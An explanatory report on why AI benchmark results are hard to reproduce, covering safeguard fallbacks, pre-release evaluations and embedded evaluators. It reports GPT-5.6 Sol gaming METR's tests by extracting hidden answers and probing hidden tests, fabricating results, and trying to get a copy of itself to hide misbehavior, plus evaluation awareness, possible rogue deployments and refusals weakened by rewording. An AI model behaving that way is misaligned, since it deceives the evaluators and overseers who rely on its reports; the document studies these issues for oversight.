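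Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 before bringing the model back. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. An outsider who reran a coding benchmark in July could therefore have got a lower score than in June, even if the weights and every other setting were identical.

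The product changed again on August 7, when an update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By then, diverted biology questions went to the newer Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Both changes would probably alter the GPQA Diamond results, because Fable 5 would answer more of the questions itself and a better model would answer many of the rest.

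In two months, the public had used at least four versions of Fable 5 under the same name, counting the change to the AI development safeguard. The list of replication details includes active safeguards, but for a model like this, a tester needs to record more than whether they were on. The record also needs the date, the fallback model and the number of tasks the fallback model answered.

### Whether later versions were easier to test

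Anthropic removed some of the obstacles when it released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Eligible customers could use both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 with zero data retention until Anthropic finished a new storage system. That system keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. It could solve the problem for testers who need to keep their questions private, but Anthropic designed it for large businesses and planned to introduce it in phases.

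Anthropic also loosened the cybersecurity classifiers. It allowed Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them. It expected about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session. Anthropic still sent professional biology research to an Opus model.

The classifiers still affected outside testing. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that refusals remained frequent on biology and cybersecurity tasks. Vals AI used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks and published the scores with and without them.

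| Benchmark | With fallback (%) | Fallback tasks counted as failures (%) | Tasks with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02 | 79.03 | 23 of 267 |
| Vals Index | 67.87 | 66.85 | – |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29 | 54.33 | – |
| SRE Bench | 22.90 | 10.69 | 195 of 262 |

Because Vals AI also gave the number of affected tasks for two benchmarks, readers can calculate Fable 5.1's score on the tasks it did alone. On SRE Bench, the 22.90% score represents 60 solved tasks and the 10.69% score represents 28. Fable 5.1 handled 67 tasks without fallback, about a quarter of the total, and solved 28 of them, or 42%. The success rate on tasks with fallback was 16%, although the 67 may have been easier than the rest. Readers who saw only the 22.90% score could not tell how many tasks the model did alone or how many of those it solved.

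Anthropic's 60% and Vals AI's 195 tasks can both be correct. Anthropic's figure is an average across Claude Code users, most of whom rarely ask about anything the classifiers would block, while a benchmark can consist almost entirely of requests they would block.

Fable 5.2, released in November, has results on all three ARC-AGI benchmarks, including 97.72% on the newest, ARC-AGI-3. The two earlier Fable models have no ARC-AGI-3 score. Better access may explain the difference, but Claude Opus 5.5 has no ARC-AGI-3 score either, and the 30-day rule never applied to Opus models. Artificial Analysis still labels its main entry for Fable 5.2 "Default Fallback", so its scores may also include another model's answers.

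### Checking the claims about Mythos

Outsiders had even less access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It gave this as the main reason for not releasing the model to the public. Instead, it offered access to organizations that maintain important software, under terms that limited their use of the model to cybersecurity work. Anthropic had not previously published a system card for a model it didn't make generally available.

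Outsiders can check some of these claims without the model. Software maintainers can confirm that a reported flaw exists, just as outsiders can check the unit distance proof. But they can't tell from the flaw whether the model worked alone, how many attempts it made, how many false alarms it raised, or whether an older model would have found the same flaw.

That last question is the easiest to test from outside, because outsiders only need to give the same code to models that anyone can use. Anthropic made this kind of comparison in the dispute over Amazon's report on Fable 5. It tested whether weaker models could identify the vulnerabilities in the report, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all could. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit only one of the vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic lists could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku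 4.5.

The comparison used the same vulnerabilities for each model, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it also used the same prompts, tools and number of attempts. The result supports only the conclusion that Amazon's examples didn't show any ability unique to Fable 5. It doesn't rule out such an ability in Fable 5 or Mythos 5, because a strong model can solve easy problems too. Anthropic was also defending its own product, so an independent repetition would be more convincing.

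Anyone who applies the same method to Mythos Preview's discoveries has to control how much code each model searches. A model that receives the faulty section has a much easier task than one that must find it in an entire operating system. If weaker models succeed only when given the faulty section, the experiment shows that they can recognize the flaw, but not that they could have discovered it. Training data can also contaminate the results. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities in the Amazon demonstration as previously known, so descriptions of them may have been in the models' training data. Mythos Preview's discoveries could also end up in training data once their details are public.

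A better test would give Mythos Preview and older models the same unfamiliar software and equal budgets, and count both real flaws and false alarms. This requires access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to outside groups, including government organizations, for tests of hacking and other serious risks. The June card for Mythos 5 has a separate section on hacking tests by AISI. The public has only Anthropic's account of how Mythos Preview made its discoveries.

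### Safety and independent checking

Anthropic's case for the classifiers is strongest in biology. Harmless and harmful research often look alike; for example, scientists who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. The company therefore blocked almost all biology questions at first, knowing that most were harmless. It argues that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release of the whole model by weeks or months.

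Outsiders, however, can't check the tests behind this decision. Anthropic says its strongest single piece of evidence on new biological weapons came from an exercise in which six biologists, each working with an AI expert, designed a way to protect crops from an invented pathogen. Three were general microbiologists and three were plant disease specialists. Two of the three generalist teams did better than all the specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage.

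The exercise had only six teams, and all of them used the model, so it can't show how large that advantage would have been without it. Another laboratory could run a larger version with a comparison group, but not with Fable 5, because its classifiers would divert most of the questions. Public testing can't determine whether the risk is smaller or larger than Anthropic thinks.

Outsiders can test the safeguards more easily than the model behind them. Anyone with an account can measure how often Fable 5 refuses harmless questions, and Anthropic opened a program for security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new classifiers and found them extremely strong. But these tests don't measure how dangerous the model is without its safeguards.

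Some people can get permission to bypass the filters. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 through one program for cybersecurity professionals and another for life scientists, though in September the model was available only to some US organizations. Anthropic has also promised government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, with staff and computing power to help. None of these arrangements is meant for an organization like Vals AI that wants to rerun ordinary benchmarks and publish the results.

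A small program giving vetted testers access would recover much of the lost information at little risk. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions that hundreds of models have already answered, so letting a vetted tester run it on Mythos 5.1 would be unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. The tester could publish the score without the answers. Tests of weapons development or hacking would still need tighter control.

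### Failed replications and outdated findings

When a model changes or disappears, researchers can mistake an outdated result for a wrong one. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes a study led by a Brown University researcher, which found that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. The researchers tested models such as GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, many of which were out of date when Axios wrote about the study in February. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that a new system can invalidate a result within a week of publication.

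A finding can be "invalidated" because newer models behave differently or because it fails to replicate on the original models. If another team repeats the therapy study with a 2026 model and finds no breaches, the original finding may still be correct for the models it covered. To find out, the team would also have to test the old models with the original prompts and grading. If the breaches reappear only in the old models, the finding doesn't apply to the new model. If they don't reappear in the old models either, the replication has failed, and the team can look for an error or a difference in the setup.

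Prompts had a large effect on the multiple-choice scores of early Mistral models, but their effect on gpt-oss was within chance. The earlier finding probably no longer applies to newer models, though the gpt-oss result doesn't refute it, because the models were different. Researchers can still download the early Mistral weights and repeat the original test, which they couldn't do with a closed model that its developer had stopped offering.

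The Fable 5 results became outdated while the model was still on sale. An outsider who tests Fable 5 today should find far fewer biology refusals than Vals AI did in June, even if Vals AI's count was correct. Nobody outside Anthropic can restore the June classifiers to confirm the original figure. The best remaining evidence is the testers' saved answers, provided they also kept logs showing which model wrote each one.

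## Outside testing before a model is released

A few outside organizations test models before the public can use them, including some versions that the developer never releases. The developer chooses these evaluators and usually asks them to look for specific dangers, such as help with hacking or biological weapons. They can get more access to a model than outsiders who rerun a benchmark after its release, but only on terms the developer accepts.

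### What evaluators and developers negotiate

The company and the outside evaluator first agree on which version of the model the evaluator will get, which could be an early checkpoint, a likely launch version or both. They also have to agree on which safeguards will stay on. Turning off the filters outside the model doesn't remove the refusals it learned in training. To see what the model could do without filters or refusals, an evaluator needs a helpful-only version, which evaluators of OpenAI's models call "railfree".

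METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI could escape human control, got such a version when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), OpenAI also provided the final checkpoint and the model's raw reasoning, the unedited text it writes while working through a problem. Testers can check this text for signs that a model is treating the task as a test or planning to cheat. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold and updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire.

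In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood that the teams would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

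Payment varies. METR accepts none for its evaluations, though companies supply access and tokens.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio, which made the Virology Capabilities Test, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, 2026. OpenAI had turned off its filter for biological content, but the models could still refuse requests. SecureBio ran each of four knowledge tests at least ten times on the later checkpoint at xhigh effort.

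| Test | Subject | Score (%) | Questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, including troubleshooting | 52.0 | 0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2 | 0 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with especially worrying viruses | 64.7 | 0.1 |
| World Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of experts have | 53.2 | 4.9 |

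The virology score was the highest SecureBio had recorded. Its margin of error is only 0.3 points, which must exclude the variation from the choice of questions, because with 322 questions that alone would give a standard error of about 2.8 points. SecureBio concludes that the model beat all the human experts, although one expert who answered only two questions on World Class Bio scored higher than the model there.

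Refusals make it hard to rank the models. Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the Human Pathogen questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Those questions may have been easier than the rest.

SecureBio also gave GPT-5.5 longer tasks. The three in ABC-Bench involve designing DNA fragments, getting such fragments past the screening that DNA suppliers use, and programming a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three without setting a record. It fully or partly refused 23% of the screening attempts, yet usually still submitted a partly correct answer.

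On ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which a model plans a protein design and uses specialist software to carry it out, GPT-5.5 also refused most tasks so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about its ability. In one case, the model declined to recommend a design tool for a risky purpose but then named several suitable tools for harmless work, so a simple count of refusals would make it look safer than it was.

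Finally, three biologists with 36 years of laboratory experience between them spent about 22 hours questioning the two checkpoints. The models tended to answer risky questions with general principles and leave out the practical details. SecureBio thinks this limits the help a novice would get, but that experienced researchers might still benefit from advice on which direction to take. Presenting a request as harmless sometimes weakened a refusal. SecureBio did not systematically test jailbreaks, so it could not say whether a determined user would get around the safeguards.

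SecureBio mostly ran different tests from OpenAI's. The virology test came closest to a rerun, since OpenAI had also tested GPT-5.5 on virology questions.

### How OpenAI described the assessment

OpenAI summarizes SecureBio's work in five paragraphs of its GPT-5.5 card. It includes SecureBio's most worrying conclusion, that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remains a critical concern, and notes that the work did not include jailbreak testing.

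OpenAI and SecureBio differ on whether the safeguards had improved. OpenAI wrote in its summary that the checkpoints had "stronger guardrails" than its previous leading model. SecureBio describes their behavior as "consistent with" that of earlier models such as GPT-5.4. SecureBio's figures don't show an improvement either. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the Human Pathogen questions, while GPT-5.5 refused 0.1%. On BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts, some of which a model should answer and others it should refuse, GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the dangerous ones.

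These comparisons don't show that the safeguards got worse, because SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 without its filter, while GPT-5.4's BioTIER result came from a test with one. OpenAI may have relied on the biologists' impressions or on an earlier draft. But its summary also leaves out that rewording could weaken refusals and that some refusals contained useful help. Readers can notice these omissions only because SecureBio published its own report.

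OpenAI's own tests of the model's design skills were less worrying. In one, GPT-5.5 had to find the only protein among five candidates that binds to its target. It succeeded within four attempts 0.4% of the time, while OpenAI's threshold for concern was 50%. In another, the model competed with Ledidi, a free program for designing DNA sequences, and won 13.8% of the time, against a threshold of 80%. ABLE measures whether a model can choose and operate such programs. A model that designs DNA badly by itself could still help someone run Ledidi, so the low scores in OpenAI's tests are compatible with SecureBio's concern.

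OpenAI notes that the checkpoints "differ slightly" from the GPT-5.5 model it released, and that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version. The difference may have mattered. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 68% on World Class Bio, about nine points above GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. The pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5 had scored 53.2%. Even if SecureBio counted refusals as failures, excluding them would raise that score only to about 56%. The rest of the gap could come from later training or from a change in SecureBio's setup.

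### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

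The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard the attempt | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | More than 270 | – |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks its own prompts and task instructions may have affected how often the model cheated, so another evaluator could find a different rate.

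OpenAI saw the same behavior. It acknowledges in its GPT-5.6 card that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, according to Research & Development World.

Despite the failed measurement, METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR had run a different test from OpenAI's, but it based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

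METR's conclusion is also weaker than OpenAI's. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI places the model below "High", a lower threshold than "Critical". A model below Critical could still be above High, so METR's finding is consistent with OpenAI's claim but doesn't confirm it.

### METR's reviews of risk assessments

METR also reviews developers' own risk assessments. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists several such reviews, including one of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research and development. Reviewers can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion without running the model. But they can't show that a score is wrong unless they get the underlying data or rerun the test.

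Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May. They also shared non-public information, such as how their staff used those models. METR ran its own benchmarks and tasks, and studied incidents that the companies had reported to it privately.

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company. METR thinks repeated assessments of a whole company are a more promising way to evaluate such risks than assessments of one model at its release.

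### Government results in OpenAI's card

Government institutes also test models before release, but readers often see their findings only in the developer's system card. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave AISI a version it was likely to launch and another that refused fewer requests.

In one AISI test, a model must complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. The best result for any model was three completions in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and GPT-5.4 had never completed it. This is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-5.4, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

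AISI used its own test rather than repeating one of OpenAI's. OpenAI has a similar set of 15 simulated attacks, and GPT-5.5 passed 14 of them (93%). This is compatible with AISI's success rate of one in ten, because OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. AISI's result would also be a pass under that rule.

AISI also tested GPT-5.5 on short, expert-level hacking tasks. The model solved 90.5% within five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. The percentages and their margins of error are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, which would make the lead only four tasks. AISI considers GPT-5.5's lead over the other models on its short tasks to be within the margin of error. It also warns that its simulated networks lack many of the defenses of real ones.

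OpenAI gives much less detail about the work of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI found no broad increase in dangerous biological capabilities compared with a version of GPT-5 without refusals. The summary contains no scores, so readers can't tell how large an increase CAISI would have considered broad.

### What later testers can't see

A customer who reruns a test after release may get only refusals, which can hide what the model is able to do. SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening used by DNA suppliers. The launch candidate refused, but the railfree version evaded one commercial screening program in most attempts, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice.

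Early testers can also report problems while the developer still has time to fix them, and some receive information they couldn't get by testing the public model. For example, OpenAI told METR about incidents during its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior.

Other researchers can rarely repeat this work because they can't get the early checkpoints, turn off the filters or read the raw reasoning, and many of the test questions are private. They can still test the safeguards on the released model. SecureBio itself did this after the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 66% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts. The best models refuse more than 90%.

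Developers also decide who gets early access. METR lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023 and produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen.

### The case for evaluators inside companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work within the companies, an arrangement known as embedding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his company's promise after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. He said evaluators would have "employee-like access".

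Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argued for the change in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as how it responds when a model misbehaves, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover.

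Apollo's other concern is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize a test and behave differently during it. The highest rate Apollo had observed by then was in Meta's Muse Spark, which it assessed in May. If a deceptive model can recognize tests, its good behavior in them is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine the training process too, including intermediate checkpoints, training data and the rewards that shaped the model's behavior.

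Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its argument about timing is convincing, but companies could deal with the timing problem by sharing checkpoints earlier, without embedding evaluators. The strongest argument for embedding is about company procedures, because evaluators need internal records and conversations with staff to judge those procedures.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access alone is not enough, and asks how to ensure that results are useful. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol supports this argument. METR had the final checkpoint, a railfree version and the raw reasoning, yet its main test produced no usable number. More access might have helped explain the model's cheating, but METR would still have needed tasks that the model couldn't cheat on. Evaluators also need permission to publish enough of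 their findings for readers to judge them.

An open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), proposed terms for such access. The forum is a group of research organizations that test AI, and the signatories include the heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis. The signatories want evaluators to have editorial control, protection from retaliation and the same access as highly privileged employees. Companies could redact sensitive information, but only for a limited time. The letter also calls for several evaluators at each company, free to report where they disagree. A second team could then check the first team's findings under the same conditions, which would partly make up for the lack of outside replication.

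### Who controls publication

The companies promised evaluators more freedom in public than they offered in private talks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Those secrets can include information that readers need to judge a model's risk.

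*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the companies' replies. Anthropic said the evaluators it had worked with before choose what to publish, but it keeps the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. Its teams had required METR to get such approval in June, so either its policy had changed or it meant only that it wouldn't interfere with conclusions.

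In November, OpenAI announced its first four embedded evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit, sets out its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's terms come from its own *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The table compares both pilots with METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

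| Term | METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Transluce pilot | Apollo pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | – | Six weeks | Four months, with six people |
| Models | Final checkpoint and railfree version | A handful, at least one of them internal-only | Selected public and unreleased models, and training checkpoints |
| Internal evidence | Questionnaire answers and some incidents | Selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Training data, test results and flagged behavior |
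| Limits on publication | OpenAI approves the post | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |

The pilots give evaluators more internal evidence than METR had, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for further access. Both evaluators can tell readers when a restriction affected their conclusions, so readers can give less weight to conclusions based on incomplete evidence.

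Critics think the pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees outside an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedding exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

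Goodfire, by contrast, will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

### Whether embedded evaluators can be independent

The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard for independence called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard has large gaps. For example, its employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies and pending job offers. It also can't stop evaluators from worrying that they won't be invited back after a harsh report. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces staff and funding ties between the forum's members and the AI industry.

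These ties give evaluators an incentive to judge developers leniently, but they aren't evidence that any evaluator has changed a finding. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior, and OpenAI still chose METR for the November program. One case isn't conclusive, partly because OpenAI had itself disclosed some of the same behavior. Stronger evidence would be a developer continuing to invite evaluators who had disputed its main safety claims.

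Transluce's restriction on internal-only models means that every result it publishes will concern a released model, so other researchers can at least test the public version for the same behavior. If they don't find it, they won't know whether Transluce was wrong or the behavior appears only under conditions they can't recreate.

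## Reporting standards, shared test code and disclosure laws

Several groups are trying to supply the details that model reports leave out. They share test code, agree on formats for recording results, advise evaluators on what to disclose, or require companies by law to report on their tests. Each of these measures can help someone repeat a result only if developers or testers use it and it supplies items on the list of replication details.

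### A shared library of benchmark code

Many benchmarks start out as research code that nobody maintains. Inspect Evals is a library of benchmarks rewritten to run in Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models. AISI created the library with Arcadia Impact, a London organization, and Canada's Vector Institute. It began in May 2024 as a set of examples and grew to more than 120 benchmarks, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. Two people who run the same version of a benchmark from the library get the same default prompt, task subset and grading code, but they still have to choose the model version, the reasoning effort and most of the other settings.

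Rewriting a benchmark can introduce errors, and *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the library's contributors look for them. Volunteers work in five-week groups, plan the method and scoring before they write any code, and test each other's work on part of the benchmark. They then run a leading model, whose score has to match the published one to within 5%. Larger gaps are fairly common because the original researchers often didn't publish settings such as the temperature, an omission that affects anyone who tries to repeat the result.

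The check is also weaker because, to limit cost, volunteers often test only a random sample that costs no more than $100 or covers 10% to 20% of the benchmark. Suppose the sample has 100 questions, the model's true score is 80%, and "5%" means five percentage points. The standard error is about four points, so a perfect rewrite would fail about one time in five. A rewrite that shifted the true score by five points would pass about half the time, so the check is better at catching a broken grader than a slightly different prompt.

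To decide how many runs a benchmark needs, Abbas and colleagues give a model 100 random questions ten times each. They then look for a number of runs, $K$, that satisfies

$$\frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{K} \ll \mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}_i),$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the model's scores on question $i$ and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average score on that question. In the invented 198-question test used earlier to show chance variation, the two quantities are 0.035 and 0.107. The noise from the model's changing answers is a third of the variance between questions after one run, and about 7% of it after five. This rule suits someone who wants to predict how the model would do on new questions. It stops too early for someone repeating a published score on the same questions, where the variation between questions cancels out.

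Users have complained about errors that these checks missed. In September 2025, Arcadia Impact collected feedback from six AISI staff and two at CAISI. Some benchmarks crashed, and others failed silently, for instance because a tool was set up wrongly or a model cheated. Updates to other software could also break a benchmark or change its behavior. Some users distrusted the rewritten benchmarks enough to do their own checks, which duplicated work the library was supposed to save. Arcadia Impact described these problems in a request for funding, so it had a reason to emphasize them. The request also includes praise from AISI researchers who rely on the library.

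On May 8, 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new benchmarks. Benchmark creators now keep the code in their own repository and add a register entry that points to one exact version. Outsiders trying to repeat a result can retrieve that version as long as the repository still exists.

However, the checks on new entries are lighter than before. According to Inspect Evals, an automatic check confirms that the repository and version exist, and Anthropic's Claude reviews whether the code contains a working test that fits its description. Neither compares scores with published results. Inspect Evals' older *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* required at least one published set of results to validate a benchmark against. The *Technical Contribution Guide* still recommends this comparison, but the maintainers no longer enforce the old quality checklist.

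The library is still active. Its November package, UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), lists Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, as the maintainer. Only pre-approved contributors can now change the code. Anyone else who finds a mistake has to submit logs that show it.

Government testers use Inspect Evals. CAISI, for example, based its version of the hacking benchmark Cybench on the library's. The library also includes some of Google DeepMind's tests of dangerous capabilities. Even when the library has code for a benchmark, an outsider can repeat a developer's score only if the developer states that it used that code, which version it used and what it changed.

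### A common format for results

Every Eval Ever, the database behind the counts of missing settings, is also a standard format for recording a result. Batzner and colleagues developed it with feedback from about 150 researchers. Each record covers who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores with a definition of each metric. It can also include the individual prompts and answers. Contributors can leave out any setting they don't know. A stricter format would have excluded most existing results, but this one accepts records that are of little use to someone trying to repeat the test. For example, 98% of entries don't identify the service that ran the model.

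One record in EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* covers Grok 2, an old xAI model. Arcadia Impact, recorded as a third party, ran the model itself on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, using version 0.3.87 of Inspect. The model's accuracy was about 0.0385 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That score is exactly one out of 26. The hardest of GAIA's three levels has 26 public questions, so Grok 2 probably got one of those right. No whole number of correct answers out of the 165 questions in the full public set gives the same result. The fields for the benchmark's name contain only "GAIA", and a reader who thought the score covered the whole benchmark would probably underestimate the model.

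The metric definitions can also prevent faulty comparisons between scores. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It equals $e^{L/N}$, where $L$ is the model's total prediction error and $N$ is the length of the text. Batzner and colleagues show that Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on one standard text if $N$ counts tokens and 8.79 if it counts words. Without the definition, someone comparing the two numbers would think they came from different models.

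The optional fifth part, the saved answers, is the most valuable for replication. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM and compared each answer's score with HELM's official records. On one benchmark, the two sets had no questions in common because a change in the data software had reordered the rows, so the same instructions picked different examples. On another, the official records for the model Pythia contained empty answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low score. On a third, about 92% of scores agreed, and chance could explain the rest. Comparing only the overall percentages would have revealed none of these causes. Even with the saved answers, the researchers couldn't explain every difference, because some records lacked details of how the model had been run.

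*How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, September 2026) presents work that joins the two projects. Every Eval Ever already has a program that converts Inspect's logs into its own format, including individual answers if the logs contain them, so a tester who uses Inspect can produce a detailed record without copying any settings by hand. If the record also identifies the exact version of the benchmark code, an outsider has most of what they need to repeat that tester's result. To repeat a developer's result, they would also need the developer's logs, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not contributed by May.

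### Government advice for evaluators

AISI and CAISI belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance in July 2026. The guidance is meant for outside evaluators running existing benchmarks with automatic grading.

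NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends recording the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code, the prompts, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort and the scoring method. Evaluators should also document whether safeguards were on, how many times they ran each question and how they combined the results. They should keep full logs of the model's answers and any grading by another model.

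The guidance covers most of the list of replication details, but it has two large gaps. It leaves out agent tests, where scaffolds and resource limits can have large effects. It also tells evaluators to keep their logs, which helps outsiders only if the evaluators share them.

Some of the advice makes results harder to compare with a developer's. NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark for tuning prompts and only the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported result, so that prompts aren't tuned on the questions that produce the final score. The separation is sensible, and NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb. But on GPQA Diamond they would leave only 40 to 59 questions for the reported result, and a score of 80% would have a standard error of five or six percentage points. NAAIMES also suggests setting aside two to five questions for early experiments and using them to check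 that results are broadly consistent with the developer's score. A model that gets 80% of questions right will get three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time, so this check could reveal only a severe fault.

Canada's AI safety institute advises both developers and outside evaluators to share as much information as possible in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry department (ISED). At a minimum, evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the method, the model's version and settings, the limitations and statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. If another model graded the answers, they should give its version and prompt.

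Under the advice, evaluators can withhold dangerous material, methods for getting around safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data. How much they disclose depends on the audience. The public might get a general description, while a government institute could see the sensitive data and the developer could see every vulnerability.

The advice on contamination conflicts with replication. ISED recommends withholding a large share of test questions, since developers can use published ones to generate similar training data, but outsiders then can't repeat the whole test. ISED proposes that impartial organizations hold the questions and run the tests. This would protect the questions, but a replicator would need one of those organizations to cooperate.

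### Signs that developers follow the standards

There is little evidence that any of this advice has changed what developers report. SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.6, published a month after the NAAIMES guidance, omits sampling settings, error bars and the number of runs. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose more, but they already reported some of these details before July.

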